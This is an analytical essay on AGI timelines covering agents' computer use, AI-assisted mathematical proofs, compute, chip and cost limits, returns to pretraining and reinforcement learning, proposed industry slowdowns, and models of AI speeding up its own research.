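For whole jobs, his argument is stronger. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff, which gives a rough idea of how much experience helps. An AI that is always a newcomer but works ten times as fast as a person could often keep up with the maintainer, but only if it can find what it needs in the code. It can't learn what one laboratory's macrophages look like or what a client said last year by working faster. Someone has to supply that knowledge again in every session or store it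 where the model will look. That is tolerable for a project of a few weeks, but a serious problem for an AI that is supposed to replace a manager.

### Screens and hands

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years improving perception and movement, so people do both without effort and don't notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning evolved more recently, and it feels hard because people are not very good at it.

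AGI concerns cognitive work, so the perception that matters most is the kind needed to use a computer. Sholto Douglas and Bricken of Anthropic told Patel in 2025 that by the end of 2026 an AI told to do a user's taxes would be able to search their email, request invoices and file the form. Patel doubted it for three reasons. First, an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could see whether it had succeeded, which makes training slow, and processing images takes extra computing power. Second, there was no store of recorded computer use comparable to the text on the internet. Third, even simple ideas take a long time to get working, as reinforcement learning on checkable problems had.

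Mowshowitz answered that doing taxes breaks down into small steps, nearly all of them common and easy to check. An agent mostly needs to be very reliable at clicking buttons and navigating menus. If a return takes 500 actions and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it will finish without a mistake less than 1% of the time. At 99.9% per action it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.99%, 95%. An agent that can catch its own mistakes can be less reliable on each action. Human accountants also make mistakes, and the ones Mowshowitz paid at a prestigious firm once forgot to include his city tax.

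The evidence from 2026 is mostly about other kinds of computer work. The jump in Remote Labor Index scores and Fable 5.2's better reading of charts suggest perception has improved quickly, but models were still poor at operating 3D software in mid-2026. Few people would trust an agent with their taxes if it failed more than half of its freelance commissions, so Douglas and Bricken's date was probably too early. Patel's date is two years later, and at the recent pace of improvement it looks reasonable or even cautious.

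An agent can also work without reading the screen. If it can download a bank statement as a file or send a request directly to the accounting program, it doesn't have to recognise a button. This makes poor visual perception less of a barrier to office work than it seemed in early 2025, although many older programs can be used only by clicking.

Robots have no such workaround. Patel notes that people can quickly learn to operate today's robots by remote control and do useful work with them. He concludes that the hardware is mostly good enough and that the missing part is software that learns as fast as a person. Without it, companies have to collect experience in a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry. The café in Stockholm and the shop in San Francisco still employ people to do the physical work. Slow progress in robotics need not delay AGI in the cognitive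 sense, though it could delay AGI as OpenAI defines it.

### From answering questions to making discoveries

In late 2024, o1 matched people with PhDs on science questions whose answers were already known. Sceptics objected in 2025 that answering such questions was far from making discoveries, and that a model trained on other people's ideas might recombine them without ever producing a new one. Open problems in mathematics are a good test of this, because the training data can't contain the solutions.

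In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, staying below n^(1+ε) for every ε > 0 once n is large enough. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model.

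The model was general-purpose and used no mathematical software. According to Wiblin, it listed the possible ways to disprove the conjecture, worked through them one by one until only one was left, and kept at that one until it succeeded. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture, so few had tried to disprove it, and the proof needed a technique from a distant branch of mathematics that few of them would have known. Everything the proof used had already been published, so a sceptic can call it recombination. But much human mathematics also consists of applying a known technique where nobody had thought to use it. If recombination can overturn a conjecture that had stood for 80 years, then being limited to recombination is a poor reason to expect no discoveries from AI.

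OpenAI's later results make it less likely that the first was just a lucky choice of problem. The company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August, and on October 6 it released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching through many cases. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," one mathematician said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), referring to mathematics' most famous prize. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the papers contained clever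 new ideas that mathematicians could use in other work once they understood them.

In November AI proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing, and then the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the claim that all the zeros that matter of a certain function (the inputs at which it equals zero) lie on a single line. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. If they are all on the line, the number of primes below n differs from its expected value by little more than √n. The October release had already shown that the zeros lie within 3/8 of the line, which limits the difference to about n^(7/8). For primes below 10⁸⁰, the November proof lowers that limit from roughly 10⁷⁰ to roughly 10⁴⁰.

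Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude tried and failed to settle the hypothesis but extended some existing results. Mowshowitz (2026) shows in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected a solution around 2035. The result also answers the suspicion that AI succeeds only at problems that happen to suit it. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had named this problem as the one to watch for decades beforehand.

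### Who had the ideas

Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about AI, objects in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that AI could not have found the proof alone. He notes that Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who guided the work for months, and argues that AGI would not have needed him. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* agrees that the proof seems to have required human expertise, but adds that this sets it apart from other recent AI results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that most of those in the October release came from a single prompt.

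Even in the Riemann proof, Claude did more than fill in details. By Alpöge's account, Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting and found the right place to try it, and Claude then "far outpaced" him. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains the decisive step. Mathematicians proved a similar statement about curves long ago, using polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of "many times over". Claude suggested imitating it with a chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain would be about √X links long, or about a thousand links for primes up to a million.

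It's less clear whether the proof contains a new kind of mathematics. In March 2026 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said that solving the problem would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between seemingly unrelated areas (quoted in Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, so new connections seem more likely. But nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole argument. A version in ordinary language is about 60,000 pages long (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the proof's ideas (2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

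These results refute the claim that AI can't discover anything people don't already know. The October results also refute the weaker claim that it can do so only with an expert's help.

### Fields without proofs

Failed attempts matter less in mathematics than in most fields. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on 372, or about 9%. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If the failed attempts cost the same, the total for each success was about $1,000 to $11,000, which is cheap for an important theorem. A biologist might need years to run eleven experiments to find one that worked, and a company would probably go bankrupt before it had tried eleven strategies.

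The results also depend heavily on checking. Aaronson notes that people have retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate, but none yet that had one. If errors get through in mathematics, where experts can at least inspect every step, they will be harder to catch in history or business strategy. A model's 4,000 theories of why a product failed might well include some good ones, but someone would have to identify them.

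AI also didn't choose these questions. Erdős and Riemann asked theirs long ago, and generations of mathematicians had established that they were worth answering. Hassabis's test for AGI is whether a system could come up with relativity from what Einstein knew, which is harder in this respect because the system would have to see that there is a problem to solve. Greenblatt's research agents and Baig and colleagues' test of research proposals showed that models were still weak at something similar in 2026. Models have begun to suggest experiments in AI research, but a program can often measure the results there.

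So the objection still applies to fields where a new idea is expensive to test or experts can't agree on whether it is good. Williams says AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast, the kind of task Patel's complaint began with.

Yet the mathematics weakens Patel's dilemma. He doubted that AI without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give models that ability. Claude also lacks that ability, but it has now supplied the decisive idea for a proof that people had failed to find for 167 years. A new learning method is harder to check than a theorem but much easier to check than a business strategy, because a developer can train a model with it and measure how fast the model learns. But a convincing test may require a large training run, which takes a great deal of money and a great many chips.

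## Limits on money, chips and data

AI has improved quickly partly because companies spend far more on chips and researchers every year, and spending can't keep growing that fast for long. The objection is that this growth will slow before AI is good enough to keep improving without it. Todd accepts much of this. He expected the slowdown to come between 2028 and 2032, and he made it the fourth premise of his argument.

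### Twelvefold growth

When Todd wrote his primer in March 2025, developers were using about four times as much computing power each year to train their leading models. Better algorithms were also making each unit of computing power about three times as effective each year. Effective compute was therefore growing about 12-fold a year (4 × 3). Over five years, that compounds to about 250,000-fold, close to the 300,000-fold increase Todd gives for the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected another step of that size by about 2028, resulting in a model that would cost around $10 billion to train.

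Going further looked much harder. The table gives his estimates, including those for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips.

| Input | By about 2028 | To go much further |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 billion for one training run, which Google, Microsoft or Meta could afford | Hundreds of billions of dollars, on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| Power | AI chips use at least 4% of US electricity | 40%, for ten times as much computing |
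| Chips | TSMC makes up to five times as many AI chips, mostly by making fewer phone chips | Fifty times as many, which would be a huge challenge |

Todd also expected a shortage of researchers. Each discovery makes the next one harder to find, so steady progress requires a workforce that keeps multiplying. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025.

To show what a slowdown would mean, he considered growth of just 50% a year in compute and algorithmic efficiency. He calculated that a leap as big as the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which takes 2.5 years at the old pace, would then need more than 14. This is right on only one reading. Two and a half years of twelvefold growth multiply effective compute by about 500. If it grows by a factor of g each year, the same increase takes

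ln 500 / ln g years

If the 50% is the combined growth of compute and algorithms, g is 1.5 and the leap takes about 15 years. But if each grows by 50%, g is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and the leap takes 7.7 years, which is still three times as long as before but only half as long as Todd's figure implies.

### Money, power and chips in 2026

Money has been easier to find than Todd feared. Wiblin puts the industry's capital spending on AI at about $600 billion in 2026, which is already in the range Todd associated with going beyond a 2028-sized model. This comparison slightly overstates the money available to train any one model, because several companies share that spending and much of it pays for running models. A tenfold increase would bring spending to $6 trillion a year, or about a fifth of US GDP. Investors are unlikely to provide that unless AI is already earning trillions.

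Todd's estimate for electricity now looks low, if anything. A gigawatt of AI data centre costs very roughly $50 billion, chips included, so $600 billion buys about 12 gigawatts. If all of it were in the United States and ran constantly, this one year's construction alone would use about 2.5% of the country's electricity.

Chips may be the tightest limit. According to Wiblin, the world's supply of AI computing power is tripling every year, but the number of machines that print the most advanced chips grows by only 20% a year. Better chips account for part of the difference. The AI industry has also taken over factory capacity that used to serve phones, computers and games consoles, and it can't keep doing that. Wiblin expects that by 2030 AI will be absorbing a huge fraction of all the chips and memory made.

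Todd estimated that chips become about 1.6 times as efficient at AI work each year. If there were no more capacity to take over and the number of machines grew by 20% a year, computing power would multiply by about 1.2 × 1.6 = 1.9 each year. The table shows how long a 500-fold increase in effective compute would take in that case.

| Yearly growth in computing power | Yearly growth from algorithms | Effective compute | Time for a 500-fold increase |
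|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 12 times | 2.5 years |
| 1.9 times | 3 times | 5.7 times | 3.6 years |
| 1.9 times | 1.5 times | 2.9 times | 5.9 years |
| 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 2.25 times | 7.7 years |

A shortage of chips would cause a delay of only about a year if algorithms kept improving at their past rate, but they might not. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, argues that researchers need a lot of computing power to find the most important improvements, and that many of these work only in very large models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, still considers a computing bottleneck plausible, although AI has already roughly doubled the speed of research without hitting one.

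Prices suggest that chips are already scarce. The rent for an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026. Over the previous decade, the cost of a given amount of computing power had fallen by about 30% a year.

### Why the limits also help the case for 2030

Todd argues that AGI is most likely before this growth slows. As a simple model, suppose AGI needs between zero and ten more tenfold increases in effective compute, with every value in that range equally likely. Twelvefold annual growth from 2027 to 2030 would provide 4.3 of those increases, which gives a 43% chance of AGI over the four years, or nearly 11% a year. If growth then falls to 2.25 times a year, the chance drops to about 3.5% a year.

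The range is invented, and a wider one would lower both numbers. But the chance per year would still fall by a factor of three, because that factor depends only on the two growth rates.

The limits therefore matter most to people who already think AGI is far off. Someone who thinks AGI needs two more tenfold increases would expect it in late 2028 with or without a slowdown in 2031. Someone who thinks it needs eight would expect it in 2034 without the slowdown and in 2041 with it. To argue against AGI by 2030, a critic has to show that growth will slow sooner than Todd expects, or that each increase now brings less improvement than before. Returns could diminish in pretraining, in reinforcement learning or in the time models spend thinking.

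### Returns to pretraining

In early 2025 many people thought pretraining was nearly exhausted. Developers had already used much of the best text on the internet, and adding worse text might not help. But Todd thought there was enough data to train a model of the size expected in 2028.

In November 2026 OpenAI released a record of what had happened. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Take a text the model has not seen, and for each token (a word or part of a word) look up the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is

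L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

where N is the number of tokens. A lower loss means better predictions, and e^(−L) is the probability that the model typically gave to the right token. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to 37%. GPT-4 had 0.91, or 40%. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, began producing the breakthroughs in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability reaches 50%.

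In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results, which cover 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. Steady growth in computing power should instead make the loss fall more slowly over time, because under the usual scaling laws each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 takes a little over five months at the recent rate and more than three years at the old one.

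The sceptics of 2025 were half right, because pretraining at OpenAI had stalled but AI as a whole had not. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from reasoning, though pretraining has since recovered.

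It is less clear whether the new rate will last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the anonymous LessWrong user gw thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up. It had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. On gw's account, OpenAI solved its problems, applied a backlog of improvements and used computing power it had been unable to use, and it can't do that again until it has built up another backlog.

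Anthropic's experience fits this reading. Wiblin reports that the company's Mythos model, said to be about five times as large as its predecessors, brought six months' worth of progress in three months, and that progress then returned to its earlier rate for the next two months. If that is typical, a company jumps ahead whenever it trains a much larger model from scratch, perhaps every year or two, and these jumps are part of the long-run trend.

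The measurements could also mislead. Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz cites, suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o in 2024, which could have hidden some improvement then but could not have caused a drop in 2026. A more serious problem is that the sample is all code. Raschka lists the share of code in the training data among the things developers adjust, and a larger share would lower this loss without making the model better at much else. Still, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a loss curve for Anthropic's models, and it falls too.

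Even a real fall in loss may not bring an equal gain in ability. General measures of ability, such as Epoch AI's index, show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas a proof or a program takes thousands of tokens that build on one another.

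The data therefore show that pretraining can still improve models, but they are weak evidence that AI as a whole is now improving seven times as fast.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning drove most of the progress while pretraining stalled, and Ord has argued that it is a very expensive way to improve a model. He cites OpenAI's charts for o1, where raising the model's score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80% took either roughly 100 times as much thinking or roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. In the step from o1 to o3, about 10 times as much reinforcement learning improved results about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens. In both cases, the increase in reinforcement learning is roughly the square of the increase in thinking.

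Other researchers had estimated that 1,000 times as much thinking is worth about 100 times as much pretraining, or roughly one generation of GPT models. Ord reasoned that reinforcement learning has to grow by the square of that 1,000 to produce the same gain. He concluded that developers would have to scale it up a millionfold to gain as much as they used to gain from one new generation.

Reinforcement learning is so inefficient because a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning and then be graded only once, as right or wrong, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction for every token.

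Developers made fast progress anyway because they started out spending almost nothing on reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total cost of training by only 9%. The next tenfold increase raises the total by 82%, and the one after that makes it 5.5 times as large. Ord guessed that about one cheap tenfold increase remained before reinforcement learning cost as much as pretraining, and that companies could afford another after that. By his conversion, those two increases together equal a third of a generation. Todd's primer tentatively projected a 40,000-fold increase between 2024 and 2028, which by the same conversion would equal about three quarters of a generation.

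However, Ord's estimate comes from one company's early reasoning models and counts only raw computing power, while developers have also improved their methods and the problems they train on. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3. The two models had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

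More recently, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models that anyone can download and found that newer ones were more capable even when their pretraining was equally good. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). About half of recent progress among open models therefore came from something other than better pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading companies' private models.

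Ord gives a strong reason to doubt that more spending alone can produce another jump like the one from GPT-4o to o3. But his estimate would imply a general slowdown only if nothing else were improving, and OpenAI's pretraining sped up at about the time the cheap gains from reinforcement learning should have been running out.

### The cost of running AI

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, used the cost of running models to argue for much longer timelines. In April 2025 he estimated a 50% chance that remote work would be fully automated within about 20 years, and a 30% chance within ten.

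Erdil began from Moravec's paradox. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at research tasks that take many steps. As AI moves on to work that human brains do well, its advantage in speed and cost should shrink. He therefore expected that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaced.

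He estimated that a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as one H100 chip. Eight billion brains would then do roughly 10²⁵. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could do 4 × 10²¹, equal to only four million brains. If the price of computing keeps falling at its usual rate, spending $10 trillion a year would provide about 10²⁶ operations a second in 20 years, about ten times the total for all human brains.

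The long delay depends on slow growth in the supply of chips. Getting from 4 × 10²¹ to 10²⁵ takes a 2,500-fold increase. If computing power keeps tripling every year, as Wiblin says it has been, the world will reach Erdil's threshold about seven years after the end of 2024, around the start of 2032.

The threshold is also too high for remote work, because it counts everyone's brain around the clock. If 500 million people do jobs that a computer could handle, and each works 40 of the week's 168 hours, their brains do an average of about 1.2 × 10²³ operations a second for work over the whole week. That is 30 times the 2024 supply of computing power, which would reach that level in early 2028 if it kept tripling every year. The real date would be later because developers need many of those chips for training, and estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. But the argument gives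 little support for a date as late as 2045 unless growth in the supply of chips slows sharply.

When AI succeeds at METR's tasks, it has kept costing about 3% as much as a person, according to Redwood Research. AI now writes hundreds or thousands of times more reasoning than it did a few years ago, but mainly because it takes on much bigger jobs, which would also cost more if people did them. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* links to the fuller analysis, which compares how fast the cost of running AI has grown with how fast the tasks have lengthened. In January 2026 Wiblin had argued that more than half of the previous year's gains came from letting models think for longer, and that AI might soon cost more than the people it was meant to replace, but he withdrew this argument after Redwood Research looked at METR's tasks.

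A developer could therefore let a model think for about 30 times as long on an important problem before paying a person to solve it became cheaper. This would bring one jump in performance, after which progress would return to its old rate. The jump would equal about half a generation by the conversion Ord used.

METR's tasks are well-defined software problems, though, and Erdil expected costs to rise on other kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index gives some support to his view. The $150 limit on each of Fable 5's attempts was 26% of the average price of human work, and most attempts still failed.

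Erdil estimates that remote workers worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year. If AI cost 3% as much as these workers, it could do all their work for $600 billion a year, which is what the industry invested in 2026. At 26%, it would cost $5.2 trillion a year, and the shortage of chips would become a serious obstacle. So the cost of running AI could delay the automation of remote work by years, but it is unlikely to delay the automation of AI research, which is mostly software work done by highly paid employees.

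### War and recession

An invasion of Taiwan is the most obvious event that could suddenly cut off the supply of chips. In February 2025 Todd cited a Metaculus forecast of a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030. He thought an invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories. Companies could keep using the chips they already had, and an emergency programme might restore some production in a couple of years, helped by TSMC's factories in Arizona. A war could also lead governments to spend far more on AI.

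The risk of such a large shock lowers the forecast less than one might expect. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance without a war and no chance with one. A 25% risk of war then lowers their overall estimate to 37.5%. The real effect would be smaller, because a war in 2029, for example, would come too late to prevent much of the progress before 2030.

A financial crisis is more likely than a war, and there was a mild warning of one in autumn 2026. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5 and ended about 12% below its October record. According to Reuters, investors worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

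A fall in share prices affects AI only when companies cut their chip orders. New chips take time to arrive, so cuts made in 2027 would mostly slow progress from 2028 onwards. Wiblin found little sign of weak demand in July, when customers were still using some AI chips at full capacity six to eight years after manufacture. But demand can change quickly. Erdil notes that the combined revenue of internet companies doubled about once a year in the 1990s. Since 2000 it has doubled at most twice, after inflation. A similar bust would hurt AI more than a general recession would, because AI companies need growing investment to keep progress at its current pace.

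### An agreed slowdown

Governments or AI companies may also deliberately slow AI development. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for an international effort to find ways to manage its speed. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss data partly for this purpose. He proposed that companies adopt common limits on loss and other measurements. Under his proposal, no company would pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

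Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but doubted that loss would work as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so companies would have a reason to put more effort into it, and Lorica adds that this kind of training has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Ivanov's results suggest that, if they apply to the leading companies, a limit on loss alone would at most halve the speed of progress, so that four years' worth would take about eight.

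Todd's 40% for the fastest scenario assumes no major pause. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of a pause long enough to rule that scenario out should lower the figure to 32%. The possibility of a pause is a sound reason to forecast AGI later, but not to think it is hard to build. The companies are discussing limits because they fear that it isn't hard. Kaplan says he wants to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. AI that could do that would also ease the shortage of researchers, which accounts for part of the slowdown Todd expects.

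## Whether AI can speed up its own development

Many forecasts that AGI will arrive within a few years assume that AI will take over AI research before money, chips and trained researchers run short. For example, Kokotajlo's 2028 date for AI that learns on the job as well as people do depends almost entirely on this assumption.

### The software feedback loop

Software efficiency is the performance developers get from a given amount of computing power. It doubles when a new algorithm gives the same performance with half the computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing power needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

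People made most of those improvements. In the software feedback loop, AI makes them:

1. A company trains a model that can do the work of an AI researcher.
2. It runs thousands of copies of the model on its chips.
3. The copies find better algorithms.
4. With those algorithms, the same chips can run more copies or a better model, which the company puts to work on the next improvement.

The loop needs no new chips, but it speeds up only if the AI workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

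2^(1/r) / 2

If r is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles efficiency, so this factor is below 1 and each doubling comes sooner than the one before. Suppose r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes a year. The second takes 1.59 times as much work, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 9.5 months. The third takes 7.6 months. In the model, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years, so something outside the model has to stop the acceleration.

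Now suppose that researchers also need chips for their experiments, and that extra labour can't replace the chips. A simple formula for research output is 2 / (1/L + 1/E), where L is labour and E is computing power for experiments, both measured relative to their starting levels. If E stays at 1, even unlimited labour can only double the output. The second doubling of efficiency still takes 1.59 times as much work, but twice as many researchers now produce only 1.33 times the output, so it takes 14 months.

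| Doubling of efficiency | r = 1.5, labour is enough | r = 1.5, chips for experiments are fixed | r = 0.7, labour is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.5 months | 14 months | 16 months |
| Third | 7.6 months | 19 months | 22 months |
| Fourth | 6.0 months | 27 months | 29 months |
| Fifth | 4.8 months | 40 months | 39 months |

In the last column, progress fizzles regardless of the chips, because ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. All three columns assume that AI does all the research from the start and that the company upgrades its AI researchers after each doubling.

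### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the loop's strength from public data. They put r at about 1, because software efficiency and the inputs to research have both been roughly tripling each year. On their figures, doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. For the loop to accelerate without more people or chips, each extra point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. They estimate the gain at about 9%, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers.

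If each point raises research productivity by 9%, doubling efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as productive. But the next doubling requires twice as much work, so it would take about a third longer than the last, and progress would slow.

This result could easily reverse, though. Estimates of how fast software efficiency grows range widely, and Cunningham and colleagues cite one of tenfold a year for all stages of training combined. If that is right and research inputs still only triple, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the loop is already strong enough. With an estimate of 2.5-fold a year for pretraining at the largest scale, the threshold rises to 18%. The 9% is uncertain too, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising.

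Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks that might cut an acceleration short, and that they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. They also called their calibration very loose.

### Erdil's objections

Erdil thinks the loop is unlikely to take off, first because a researcher's job is as messy as other jobs. People who expect AI to automate it soon tend to picture someone writing code and thinking about results, which leaves out much of what happens in a real workplace. If he is right, AI will take over AI research at about the same time as remote work in general, which is too late for the loop to speed up the automation of remote work.

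Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, answers a similar objection by arguing that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that kind of work. AI could also speed up research without doing all of it. If choosing what to work on takes a tenth of researchers' time and AI does everything else, their output could rise as much as tenfold.

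Erdil's second reason is that there won't be enough chips to run the extra experiments needed for that tenfold gain. Experiments already use most of the computing power that AI companies devote to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went into the final training of models it released. AI systems doing research also need chips to run, so they compete with their own experiments for computing power. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

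One reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a small model, the company can run twice as many experiments on small models. This works only if small experiments predict results in large models, and Erdil thinks they often don't, because many of the most important improvements are useless at small scale. His objection is therefore strongest for the basic design of models and for pretraining methods, and weaker for work such as making existing code run faster, which researchers can test with little computing power.

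The historical data don't settle how well labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour can replace computing power fairly easily in one model, as in the first column of the table above, but not in the other, which allows for experiments growing along with the largest models. The data also come from a period when AI did hardly any of the research.

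Even easy improvements can run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity and so can run at most twice as fast. They expect AI to cause growth spurts, in which it quickly improves the parts of training it is good at, and then the other parts limit progress.

Erdil gives a rough 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress will run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubles. He calls his own arguments "not very strong" and says that if they fail, the odds of a runaway loop are about even. Together, these estimates imply only about a one-in-five chance that all his arguments fail, so he seems fairly confident in them despite that description. Because a tenfold acceleration is a very high bar, someone can agree with his 10% and still expect AI to double or triple the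 pace of research.

### What the companies report

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to *When AI builds itself*. But nobody knows how to convert a share of code into a gain in speed, as Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out. AI can write most of the lines while raising output only slightly.

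Anthropic also reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to them for that long.

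In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of AI tools with 16 experienced developers. The developers chose 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

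The slowdown probably no longer holds. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, in which developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less. Neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought both figures probably understated the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and kept some of their tasks out of the trial. The models had also become much better by 2026.

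In the first trial, the developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake in the poll, their real gain was about 2.7 times. This correction is crude, since people may judge large gains more accurately than small ones.

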